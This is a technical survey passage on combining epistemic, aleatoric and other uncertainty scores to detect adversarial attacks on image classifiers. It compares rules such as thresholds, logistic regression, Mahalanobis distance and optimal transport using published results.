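Tuna and colleagues applied the ratio to attack detection, using the variance split and dropout. However, a small denominator can magnify a minor disagreement between passes. Suppose that 50 dropout passes all give one of two classes a probability of 0.999. The epistemic variance and the ratio are then both zero. If a single pass gives that class 0.5 instead, the ratio rises to 0.8, and if it gives 0.01, the ratio rises to 16. The ratio is only 4.3 when half the passes give 0.95 and half give 0.05, so an input on which 49 of 50 passes agree can score almost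 four times as high as one on which they split evenly.

Adding a small constant to the denominator limits this effect. With a constant of 0.01, the input with one stray pass scores 1.7 and the evenly split one scores 3.5. The constant is another setting to choose, and the right value depends on the typical size of the aleatoric variance.

The ratio can also fall when both kinds of uncertainty rise, if the aleatoric part rises by a larger factor. In one of Tuna and colleagues' tests, BIM attacked images of clothing with a budget of 0.12. The AUROC was 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty, 0.72 for aleatoric uncertainty and 0.33 for their ratio. Under PGD at the same budget, the AUROCs of the separate scores were almost unchanged (0.71 and 0.73), but the ratio's was 0.69. This large difference between similar attacks might come from small denominators, although the paper doesn't investigate it. The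 ratio did well on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.95 against BIM at a budget of 0.04.

### Separate thresholds joined by "or"

A detector can also give each score its own threshold and flag an input if any score crosses its threshold. Only the thresholds need fitting, and clean inputs are enough to set them. A threshold can be a lower limit, so one rule can flag inputs with either high mutual information or unusually low predictive entropy.

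Every extra threshold can add false alarms. Suppose a detector flags an input when either of two scores crosses its threshold, and each threshold alone flags 5% of clean inputs. If the scores are independent, a clean input passes both with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the combined false alarm rate is 9.75%. The rate stays at 5% if the scores always cross their thresholds together and rises to 10% if they never cross together. Setting each threshold to flag 2.5% of clean inputs keeps the combined rate at or below 5% in every case. A less conservative method is to run the complete rule on held-out clean inputs and adjust the thresholds until it flags 5% of them.

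This rule does not count evidence from scores just below their thresholds. If both scores are higher than on 94% of clean inputs, neither crosses a threshold that flags the top 5%, even though the two together may be more suspicious than one slightly higher score. A designer can use this evidence by converting each score to a p-value, the share of clean inputs with a score at least as suspicious, and then combining the p-values. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) recommends this conversion over averaging scores or rescaling them to between 0 and 1, because rescaling does not correct for differences in the shapes of their distributions.

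*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) describes the classical ways of combining p-values. Its task is out-of-distribution detection, or recognizing inputs from outside the training distribution without having seen examples of them. The table applies four of these methods to two pairs of p-values. The last two columns give the combined p-value, assuming the scores are independent.

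| Method | What it uses | 0.06 and 0.06 | 0.01 and 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | The smallest p-value | 0.120 | 0.020 |
| Simes | Each p-value divided by its rank, then the smallest result | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| Fisher | The sum of the logarithms | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| Stouffer | The sum of the equivalent normal scores | 0.014 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni's method is the "or" rule with the threshold divided among the scores. It works best when one score is extreme, while Fisher's and Stouffer's methods work better when several scores are moderately high. But this advantage depends on the scores being independent. If the normal scores have a correlation of 0.9, Stouffer's combined p-value for the first pair should be 0.055 instead of 0.014, which is hardly better than either p-value alone.

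### Logistic regression

If labelled attacks are available, a designer can fit the weights instead of choosing them. Logistic regression models the log-odds that an input is an attack, which is the logarithm of its probability of being an attack divided by its probability of being clean:

log-odds = b₀ + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + …

Here s₁ and s₂ are the scores, and the fitted coefficients are those that make the observed labels most probable. The result is still a weighted sum, but the weights can be negative.

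Tuna and colleagues used five scores: epistemic uncertainty, aleatoric uncertainty, their ratio, predictive entropy, and a closeness score. To get the closeness score, they trained a second network to predict an image's true class from the last hidden layer of the classifier. The score is the probability that the second network gives to the class the classifier chose. They trained this second network on clean images, noisy images and images attacked with BIM, so one of the five inputs to the regression had already used attacks. They then fitted the regression with attacked images labelled 1, and clean and noisy images labelled 0. (How much this combination gained is a question for the next section.)

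The pool contained a clean and a noisy copy of each attacked image, so a third of its images were attacked. The intercept b₀ reflects that share. If attacks are much rarer in deployment, the fitted probabilities will be far too high, but the ranking of inputs will be the same. A designer can therefore ignore the probabilities and set the threshold using clean inputs.

The other coefficients are easy to misread because each gives the change in log-odds when one score rises by one unit and the others stay the same, whereas uncertainty scores usually rise and fall together. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) applied the entropy split to twelve methods for producing plausible predictions in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. The rank correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric parts was at least 0.78 for all twelve on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. They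 attribute some of this correlation to the data, since ambiguous images are also less common in ImageNet, but estimate that the data can account for a correlation of at most 0.45.

A simple model shows what such correlations do to the coefficients. Suppose that clean and attacked scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread and the same correlation ρ. Suppose also that an attack raises the two standardised scores by δ₁ and δ₂ on average. The best coefficients are then

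b₁ = (δ₁ − ρδ₂) / (1 − ρ²)

b₂ = (δ₂ − ρδ₁) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the attack raises mutual information by 1 and expected entropy by 0.5. If the two scores are uncorrelated, their coefficients are 1 and 0.5. If their correlation is 0.9, the coefficients are about 2.9 and −2.1. The second coefficient is negative because expected entropy rises less than one would expect from the rise in mutual information. With the same correlation, an attack that raised expected entropy by 0.95 instead would give coefficients of about 0.8 and 0.3. A negative coefficient is therefore not evidence that attacks lower aleatoric uncertainty, and coefficients fitted on different datasets may differ considerably.

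In the extreme case, the coefficients have no unique values. A designer who includes predictive entropy, expected entropy and mutual information can add any number to the coefficients of the last two and subtract it from the coefficient of the first without changing any prediction.

One way to avoid this is to choose scores that overlap less. Mucsányi and colleagues paired an ordinary network's uncertainty with the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training classes. The two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15. Tuna and colleagues' closeness score serves a similar purpose, because it uses internal features instead of the spread of the predictions.

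### Distance from the clean data

A detector can also measure how unusual an input's combination of scores is compared with those of clean inputs. This requires no labelled attacks, which are not always available, and no assumption about whether an attack will raise or lower each score.

For two standardised scores z₁ and z₂ with correlation ρ, the derivation begins by replacing them with their sum and difference:

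u = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

v = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

On clean inputs, u has variance 1 + ρ, v has variance 1 − ρ, and the two are uncorrelated. Dividing each square by its variance and adding the results gives the squared distance:

D² = u² / (1 + ρ) + v² / (1 − ρ) = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

For any number of scores, the same quantity is D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ), where s is the vector of scores, and μ and Σ are its mean and covariance matrix, both estimated from clean inputs alone. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, applied here to uncertainty scores instead of internal features. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weighting to combine two statistics computed on batches of images.

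For standardised scores of (2, 2), D² is 8 if the scores are uncorrelated but only 4.2 if their correlation is 0.9, because when two scores nearly always move together, the second adds little evidence to the first. For (2, −1), D² rises from 5 without correlation to 45 with a correlation of 0.9, because scores that usually move together have moved in opposite directions. If clean scores follow a normal distribution, D² exceeds 5.99 for 5% of clean inputs. At that threshold, the detector flags only (2, 2) if the scores are uncorrelated and only (2, −1) if their correlation is 0.9.

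Changing the sign of every score doesn't change D², so (−2, −2) has the same D² as (2, 2). The detector can therefore flag unusually certain inputs, whereas a sum gives (−2, −2) a score of −4, which counts as very safe. If the scores are uncorrelated, D² is 8, which is above the threshold. If their correlation is 0.9, D² is only 4.2, and both scores would have to fall to about −2.4 before the detector flagged the input.

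The next table compares the rules on the same inputs, with a correlation of 0.9 and thresholds that give a false alarm rate of 5% (at most 5% for the "or" rule). It assumes that clean scores are normally distributed. The logistic rule uses the coefficients 2.9 and −2.1 from the example above.

| Rule | Flags if | (2, 2) | (2, −1) | (−2, −2) | (−2.5, −2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | z₁ + z₂ > 3.21 | Flags (4) | Accepts (1) | Accepts (−4) | Accepts (−5) |
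| "Or" | z₁ or z₂ > 1.96 | Flags | Flags | Accepts | Accepts |
| Logistic | 2.9z₁ − 2.1z₂ > 2.23 | Accepts (1.6) | Flags (7.9) | Accepts (−1.6) | Accepts (−2.0) |
| Distance | D² > 5.99 | Accepts (4.2) | Flags (45) | Accepts (4.2) | Flags (6.6) |

Because the distance is sensitive in every direction, it can also flag harmless inputs. If z₁ is mutual information and z₂ is expected entropy, (2, −1) means that the models' predictions disagree unusually strongly while each is fairly confident, which is plausibly a sign of an attack. The point (−1, 2) has the same distance of 45, but it means that the models make similar, uncertain predictions, which could just be due to unclear handwriting.

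Reehorst and Schniter propose a rule that counts only deviations in the suspicious direction. In its simplest form, it sets every standardised score below zero to zero and adds up the squares. This gives 8 for (2, 2), 4 for (2, −1) and 0 for (−2, −2), so it cannot flag unusual certainty. The version they recommend also lets scores below zero lower the total slightly. This version detected out-of-distribution inputs better than the four classical methods. They assume the scores are independent in deriving it, though they don't expect this to be true in practice.

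A high correlation also makes the distance sensitive to estimation error. For (2, −1), D² is 30 if the estimated correlation is 0.85 and 65 if it is 0.93. The shape of the distribution also matters. Uncertainty scores cannot go below zero, and on a well-trained network most clean inputs score close to zero. If a score's clean average is only one standard deviation above zero, its standardised value can never fall below −1, and the detector may never detect the unusual certainty it is supposed to flag. Converting each score to its rank among clean inputs, and then to the matching value of a normal distribution, allows values well below −1.

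### Ordering vectors by optimal transport

The Mahalanobis distance describes clean scores only by their mean and covariance, which summarize a skewed distribution poorly. Kotelevskii, Fishkov and colleagues (2025) use the whole distribution of clean scores in their method VecUQ-OT, described in *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport*. They also object to adding aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, because the true class probabilities may have no meaning on an input unlike anything in the training data. The aleatoric estimate can then be arbitrary, which makes the sum arbitrary too.

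Numbers have a natural order but vectors do not, so the method has to construct one:

1. For each input in a set of clean, unlabelled calibration data, compute m uncertainty scores, rescale each to run from 0 to 1, and stack them into a vector.
2. Create an equal number of reference points, by default spread evenly over an m-dimensional cube with one corner at zero.
3. Match the calibration vectors to the reference points so that the total squared distance between them is as small as possible. This is the optimal transport step. An added entropy term lets each vector share its weight among several reference points, which makes the problem quicker to solve.
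4. For a new input with score vector s, take a weighted average of the reference points. The weight on point rⱼ is proportional to vⱼ · exp(−‖s − rⱼ‖² / λ), where the matching determines vⱼ and λ controls the smoothing.
5. Use the distance of this average from zero as the combined score, and treat a larger distance as greater uncertainty.

An average of reference points can never lie outside the cube, so the method cannot tell extreme inputs apart by how far they lie beyond the calibration data. Kotelevskii and colleagues also worried that the averages for such inputs would collapse towards the middle of the cube, so they added artificial "anchor" vectors, with each score set either to zero or to five times its calibration maximum (15 anchors for four scores). The anchors made almost no difference. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC was 0.918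 with or without them. This may be because, under the formula in step 4, the weight concentrates on the reference points furthest in the direction of s as s moves away from the cube, so the average should move towards the edge even without anchors.

How the scores were rescaled mattered far more. In one test, rescaling each score separately gave an AUROC of 0.835, while applying a single scale to all of them gave 0.42, which is worse than chance. One of the scores was the Mahalanobis score of the network's internal features, which can be much larger than the other scores.

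The main image experiments used ensembles of four networks and combined four scores: total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and the Mahalanobis score. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) or TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). The first row of the table shows averages over nine pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, and the other rows show averages over the three training datasets. Selective prediction is measured by the area under the curve of selective accuracy against the share of inputs kept.

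| Task | VecUQ-OT | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution detection (AUROC) | 0.874 | 0.872 | 0.848 | 0.837 | 0.661 |
| Finding misclassified inputs (AUROC) | 0.880 | 0.882 | 0.877 | 0.857 | 0.639 |
| Selective prediction (area) | 0.933 | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.929 | 0.822 |

VecUQ-OT was therefore about as good as total uncertainty alone. It was best or tied for best on six of the nine pairs of datasets, and including the weak Mahalanobis score did not lower its performance. But it did not always match its best component. When Kotelevskii and colleagues combined four versions of epistemic uncertainty, the combination averaged 0.844 over all tasks, compared with 0.853 for the best version alone. The gain was clearer on text, where VecUQ-OT averaged 0.594 and its best component 0.584 across three language models and three datasets. These numbers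 measure how well each score identified poor answers to reject, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

None of these experiments used attacked inputs. The closest test used ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that are hard for classifiers. On it, VecUQ-OT had an AUROC of 0.847, compared with 0.846 for total uncertainty.

A toy experiment suggests how VecUQ-OT might handle an attack that leaves the classifier confident. Kotelevskii and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate two groups of points, then placed a third, unfamiliar group where the classifier was overconfident. One minus the highest class probability had an AUROC of 0.099 for detecting the unfamiliar points, while the Mahalanobis score and VecUQ-OT both had 1.000. The combination worked because one of its scores rose. If an attack lowered every score, the resulting vector would lie close to zero, and VecUQ-OT would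 rank the attacked input among the most certain.

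## How much does combining help, and against which attacks?

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, built an early combined detector. They ran each image through a dropout network 50 times, measured the variance of each class's probability, and averaged over the classes. This is the epistemic part of the variance split. They paired it not with aleatoric uncertainty but with a density score, which measures how closely the training data surround the image in the network's last hidden layer:

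density(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

Here φ(x) is the layer's output for image x, the sum covers the training images xᵢ of the predicted class, and σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. If the network classifies an altered image of a dog as a cat, but the layer's output is unlike its outputs for the training images of cats, the density is low.

The two scores should detect attacks that end in different places. An altered image that crosses the decision boundary but stays far from the wrong class's training data has a low density. If it ends close to both the boundary and that data, its density may look normal, but its predictions should vary across dropout passes. Feinman and colleagues expected the most difficulty with images that end close to the wrong class's data and far from the boundary, where both scores may look normal.

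They combined the scores with logistic regression and tested the detector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The attacks included the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which makes large changes to a few influential pixels, and a version of CW that limits the number of changed pixels. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Images whose variance rose | Images whose density fell | AUROC of the combined detector |
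|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74.7% | 70.1% | 0.722 |
| BIM-A (stops at the boundary) | 83.4% | 76.4% | 0.811 |
| BIM-B (continues past it) | 4.0% | 98.8% | 0.954 |
| JSMA | 93.5% | 91.5% | 0.915 |
| CW | 92.9% | 92.4% | 0.922 |

Feinman and colleagues concluded that attacks generally raise uncertainty, but BIM-B raised it on only 4.0% of the CIFAR-10 images. The detector could still recognize these attacks by their low density, and the regression may also have learned to treat low variance as a sign of an attack. On MNIST, where BIM-B raised the variance on 60.7% of images, the detector's AUROC was only 0.821. The combination beat each score alone in Feinman and colleagues' ROC curves, but they reported AUROCs only for the combination, so the size of the gain is unclear.

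The paper describes fitting the regression to attacks on training images, using all the attack methods. Its published code, *detecting adversarial samples*, instead takes one attack at a time, fits the regression to scores from test images, and computes the AUROC on the same scores. This code may not be the version behind the published results, since it also lacks the CW attack.

Feinman and colleagues tested the detector only against attackers who ignored it, and later attackers evaded it by taking it into account. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) proposes adversarial retraining to make detectors harder to evade in this way. The survey *Adversarial Examples* objects that the detector works only on networks with dropout, and that batch normalization has proved better at preventing overfitting.

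### Adding aleatoric uncertainty

Tuna and colleagues kept the 50 dropout passes and the logistic regression, but gave the regression the five scores described in the previous section, including aleatoric uncertainty and the closeness score. They released the work in 2020 and revised it in 2021.

Tuna and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with two, four and six convolutional layers respectively. The networks were 99.10%, 91.52% and 80.79% accurate, the last of which is low by current standards. The attacks were FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool and CW, each with two perturbation budgets per dataset. Most budgets used the max norm, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. For CW, they converted the budgets to the L2 norm, so 0.30 on MNIST became about 4.07.

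Tuna and colleagues attacked one image with BIM at increasing budgets ε to see how the scores changed. Epistemic uncertainty, aleatoric uncertainty and predictive entropy all rose at first and came close to their highest values at the budget where the network began to misclassify the image. They call this the low-confidence interval. With larger budgets, the network became confident in the wrong class and all three scores fell. In this high-confidence interval, uncertainty no longer separates attacked images from clean ones.

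The closeness score is meant for the high-confidence interval. If the classifier classifies an altered 3 as an 8, the second network should still recognize a 3 from the internal features and give 8 a low probability. In the paper's example, the classifier began to make mistakes at ε = 0.12, and the closeness score fell to zero.

The table gives a selection of the AUROCs. "All five" is the logistic regression.

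| Dataset, attack and ε | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Ratio | Predictive entropy | Closeness | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, BIM, 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| MNIST, BIM, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| FashionMNIST, BIM, 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, BIM, 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool, 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
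| CIFAR-10, CW, 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.72 |

For BIM on MNIST, as ε rises from 0.12 to 0.30, the AUROC of epistemic uncertainty falls from 0.93 to 0.60 and that of aleatoric uncertainty from 0.95 to 0.64. Because they fall together, neither can make up for the other's decline. The AUROC of the closeness score rises from 0.77 to 0.98 and accounts for nearly all of the combined detector's 0.99.

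Still, which uncertainty detects attacks better depends on the attack. Across the three datasets and both budgets, epistemic uncertainty had the higher AUROC in 10 of 12 tests against DeepFool and CW, and aleatoric uncertainty had the higher AUROC in 10 of 12 tests against BIM and PGD. This is possibly because DeepFool and CW leave images near the decision boundary, where small differences between dropout passes change the predicted class. Ambiguous clean images near the boundary also have high aleatoric uncertainty, so the aleatoric score may produce more false alarms.

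The CIFAR-10 results for BIM are harder to explain. When ε doubled from 0.02 to 0.04, the AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.89 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.84 to 0.94 for aleatoric uncertainty. If high uncertainty was the sign of an attack, these results conflict with Feinman and colleagues' finding that BIM-B lowers dropout variance on nearly all CIFAR-10 images. Tuna and colleagues don't state whether they treated high or low uncertainty as suspicious. They may have fitted a regression to each score separately, which could have learned to flag low uncertainty. That would be consistent with only the ratio having AUROCs below 0.5, since its extreme values could make such a regression fit the wrong direction. If so, uncertainty on CIFAR-10 rises under DeepFool and falls under BIM, even though its AUROC is high for both attacks.

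### The gain over the best single score

The gain for each test is the AUROC of the full set of scores minus the highest AUROC of any single score. The original values have two decimals, so a gain of 0.01 could be mostly rounding error.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.12 | MNIST, 0.30 | FashionMNIST, 0.03 | FashionMNIST, 0.12 | CIFAR-10, 0.02 | CIFAR-10, 0.04 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
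| FGSM | 0 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| BIM | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.025 |
| PGD | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.023 |
| DeepFool | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.018 |
| CW | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.022 |

The average gain is about 0.02 for every attack. Combining helped most against BIM on FashionMNIST at the smaller budget, where no single score exceeded 0.78 and the full set reached 0.85.

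A small gain in AUROC can matter when the AUROC is already high. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, the rise from 0.94 to 0.96 against DeepFool on CIFAR-10 increases the detection rate from about 71% to 80% at a 5% false alarm rate. The rise from 0.71 to 0.72 against FGSM on the same dataset increases it only from about 19% to 21%. Feinman and colleagues also found FGSM the hardest attack to detect on CIFAR-10. Some FGSM attacks probably failed to change the label, which makes detecting them harder but less important.

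The gain looks larger if the defender has to choose one score without knowing the attack. Over all 30 tests, epistemic uncertainty had the best average of the five scores, at 0.84, while the full set averaged 0.92. But this comparison is only fair if the regression also used the same weights against every attack.

In the abstract of the 2022 journal version, Tuna and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.99 for well-known attacks. In the 2021 results, the full set scored 0.99 or higher in 7 of the 30 tests, and its lowest AUROC was 0.71.

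### Where the gain comes from

Results for the full set of scores don't show what combining epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty achieves, because the set also includes the closeness score. Tuna and colleagues trained that score's network on images attacked with BIM, using ε = 0.2 for MNIST, 0.07 for FashionMNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10, each between the two budgets in the tests. So when they test the detector on BIM, one of its five scores comes from a network trained on very similar examples. PGD makes similar changes to an image, so it is hardly a new attack for this network either.

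On CIFAR-10, the closeness score had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.96 against BIM and PGD, 0.77 to 0.80 against DeepFool and CW, and only 0.53 and 0.55 against FGSM. These differences could mean it learned features specific to BIM. On MNIST at ε = 0.30, however, its AUROC was at least 0.91 against every attack, so it can transfer to other attacks to some extent.

Tuna and colleagues explain the closeness score's poor results at low budgets differently. They say many of those attacks failed to change the classifier's label, so the second network agreed with the classifier and the score stayed high. If so, some of the low AUROCs reflect failed attacks that didn't need to be flagged.

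The results don't include a detector with only epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The nearest substitute is predictive entropy, the sum of the two parts. Its AUROC exceeded the higher of the epistemic and aleatoric AUROCs in only 1 of the 30 tests, and then by 0.01. Against CW on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.02, predictive entropy had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.94 for epistemic uncertainty alone. Adding the parts with equal weights therefore brought no benefit, and sometimes did harm. (This comparison is approximate, because Tuna and colleagues calculated the two parts from variances.)

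Unequal weights might do better. Against CW in the same test, the full set beat epistemic uncertainty alone by 0.03. Some of that gain could come from giving aleatoric uncertainty a negative weight, or all of it from the closeness score. Refitting the regression without the closeness score would distinguish these explanations.

### Fitting and testing on the same attack

Tuna and colleagues trained the regression on all of their attacked, clean and noisy images, which they took from the test set. They mention no separate images for evaluating it, so they seem to have tested it on the same images, as Feinman and colleagues' code does.

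Overfitting probably inflated the AUROCs only slightly. If every correctly classified test image was attacked, each pool contained between 24,000 and 30,000 samples. A regression with six coefficients (five weights and an intercept) can barely overfit that many samples.

Fitting the weights to a known attack could matter far more. The paper doesn't state whether each attack had its own regression, but the results suggest that it did. The full set matched or beat the best single score in all 30 tests, even though the best score varied from one test to the next. A regression with one set of weights for every attack would probably have done worse than the best single score in at least one test. If each attack did have its own regression, the average of 0.92 applies to a defender who knows which attack is coming.

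### Do the two scores carry separate information?

Adding aleatoric uncertainty to a detector can help only if it provides information that the epistemic score lacks. Mucsányi and colleagues found high correlations between the two parts of the entropy split (at least 0.78 on ImageNet), which makes this doubtful. They found similarly high correlations with the Bregman decomposition, another way of splitting uncertainty, and adding more epistemic uncertainty to the dataset hardly lowered them.

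They estimated that the data can account for a correlation of at most 0.45, using images that each had labels from several people. They treated disagreement between the labels as the true aleatoric uncertainty and compared it with the networks' epistemic uncertainty. They conclude that flaws in the formulas cause the much higher correlations between the estimates of the two uncertainties.

They also tested how well each score measured its own kind of uncertainty. The test for epistemic uncertainty was to distinguish ImageNet photographs from corrupted copies. When the best ensemble method used the epistemic part of the entropy split instead of the best available score, it did no better than an ordinary network. The test for aleatoric uncertainty was to predict how much people would disagree about an image. Nearly all the methods had rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.46 with human disagreement.

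The Mahalanobis score was best at recognizing the corrupted images, and it was uncorrelated with human disagreement. But this result has the same weakness as the closeness score's. Mucsányi and colleagues had tuned the Mahalanobis score on corruptions as severe as those in the test, and its advantage vanished when they made the corruptions one level stronger.

None of these tests used adversarial attacks, and combining the two uncertainties could still help even if they are highly correlated on clean images. Against DeepFool on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.04, epistemic uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.93 and aleatoric uncertainty 0.87. Under the normal model behind the regression coefficients in the previous section, the best weighted sum would have an AUROC of about 0.97 if the two were uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.76, aleatoric uncertainty would add nothing. With a correlation of 0.93, the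 AUROC would be about 0.95, because the regression could subtract aleatoric uncertainty to remove variation that the two scores share.

However, the weights that help against DeepFool can worsen detection of another attack. In the same model, with a correlation of 0.93, using them against BIM at the same budget would give an AUROC of about 0.74, although aleatoric uncertainty alone reached 0.94. If BIM lowers both scores on CIFAR-10, as Feinman and colleagues' results suggest, the AUROC would instead be about 0.26. The model is too simple to predict real detection rates, but it shows that combining two highly correlated scores can help detect one attack and make another harder to detect.

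Results on small datasets may not carry over to larger ones either. Mucsányi and colleagues ranked the methods on thirteen tasks, and for nine of them the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rankings had a correlation of 0.5 or less. Tuna and colleagues used no dataset larger or more varied than CIFAR-10.

### Objections to the distinction

Some researchers object to the distinction itself, not just to the formulas for measuring it. Mucsányi and colleagues argue that there is no general quantity called uncertainty for a method to measure. They recommend defining a task precisely and choosing the estimator that performs best on it. For attack detection, this would mean judging a score by the attacks it catches, whether or not it measures epistemic uncertainty.

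*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) argues that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. "Aleatoric uncertainty" can mean the entropy of the process that generated the training data, the entropy of the data used for evaluation, or the entropy that a model's predictions would still have after training on unlimited data. With finite data, expected entropy only estimates the last of these, and the estimate can be very inaccurate. Mutual information can likewise be a very inaccurate estimate of how much uncertainty further data would remove.

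These meanings differ for adversarial examples. A clear photograph of a dog still looks clear to a person after an attack, so its true label is no more ambiguous than before. But the attack can considerably raise or lower the network's expected entropy. A detector that uses the "aleatoric" score therefore relies on a change in the network's predictions, not in the ambiguity of the image.

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose to start from the decision a system has to make and the loss from getting it wrong. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available action under the system's own beliefs. This equals the variance when the loss is squared error, and the entropy when it is the logarithmic loss for predicted probabilities. On this view, variance and entropy as measures of total uncertainty suit different decisions, and neither is correct in general.

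Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual definition and the usual measure can contradict each other. The definition says that epistemic uncertainty is the part that more training data would remove, while the measure is mutual information. Young's counterexample has two kinds of input, A and B:

1. Every training example is of type A, and its label is the result of a fair coin toss.
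2. The label of every type B input equals one hidden bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1.
3. The type A labels don't depend on the hidden bit, so no number of them helps to predict the label of a type B input.
4. Anyone who knew the bit could predict that label perfectly. All of the uncertainty, 0.693 nats, is therefore mutual information, and the aleatoric part is zero.
5. A single labelled example of type B reveals the bit and removes all of the uncertainty.

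This uncertainty is entirely epistemic according to the measure, but not epistemic at all according to the definition, because more of the same training data never reduces it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind can remove and a part that requires data from a different source. If adversarial examples lie in regions that contain no natural images, some of the uncertainty about them may be of the second kind. More ordinary photographs would not reduce it, but labelled adversarial examples might.

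Young's other results concern ensembles, which the paper says can be used for adversarial detection. In one idealised setting, training leads every network to the same predictions, so their disagreement shrinks to zero even though the epistemic uncertainty remains. In another, the networks fit a fixed dataset exactly, and their disagreement depends on how large the designer makes the random starting weights. Young expects practical ensembles to fall between these settings. If so, changing the training procedure can change the epistemic score even when the data provide the same information, and a designer would need to refit a detector's weights and threshold after retraining the networks.

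Bickford Smith and colleagues still consider the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty clearly useful for deciding which new data to collect, because labelling more examples is wasteful if their outcomes are random. They think mutual information can help with that choice because it approximates how much the next label would reveal about the model's parameters, even if it poorly estimates what unlimited data would achieve. Young also keeps the aleatoric category and subdivides only the epistemic one.

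When used for detection, expected entropy and mutual information can behave differently even if neither measures exactly what its name suggests. Smith and Gal's blended digits separated ambiguity from unfamiliarity, and in Tuna and colleagues' results the better score depended on the attack. Mucsányi and colleagues recommend using separately designed estimators to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, such as an ordinary network's entropy and the Mahalanobis score, instead of splitting a single set of predictions into two parts.

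## Can networks that output evidence detect attacks by discounting it?

Dropout and ensembles measure disagreement between several predictions for the same input. An evidential network's output describes a range of plausible predictions, so one pass is enough to calculate both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. An attack can still make such a network confident in a wrong class, so some recent detectors look for signs that the network's evidence is unreliable and reduce it accordingly.

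### Evidence and vacuity

Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, describe the usual construction. The designer replaces the final softmax with a function that never outputs a negative number, and its output eₖ is the evidence for class k. Common choices are the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative values into zero, a smooth version of it called softplus, and the exponential function. Adding one to each class's evidence gives

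αₖ = eₖ + 1

S = Σ αₖ

The values αₖ define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over probability vectors. Its mean, which gives class k a probability of αₖ/S, is the network's prediction. The larger S is, the more closely the distribution clusters around this mean. With K classes, the vacuity is K/S, which equals 1 when there is no evidence for any class and approaches zero as the total evidence grows.

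Probability vectors drawn from the Dirichlet distribution take the place of the separate models in the entropy split. No sampling is necessary, because the average entropy of these vectors has an exact formula. If every αₖ is a whole number, it is

expected entropy = h(S) − Σ (αₖ/S) · h(αₖ)

where h(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. (For other values, the digamma function replaces h.) Mutual information is again the predictive entropy minus the expected entropy. The table shows three possible outputs for ten classes, with entropies in nats.

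| Evidence | Vacuity | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.303 | 1.929 | 0.374 |
| 45 units for each of two classes | 0.1 | 1.083 | 1.044 | 0.039 |
| 90 units for one class | 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.462 | 0.038 |

Vacuity depends only on the total evidence, so it is the same for the last two outputs, and mutual information is nearly the same. Expected entropy is more than twice as high when the evidence is divided between two classes. But it is highest when there is no evidence, even though that output is supposed to represent a lack of knowledge, not an ambiguous image. Mutual information and expected entropy therefore both rise when evidence disappears.

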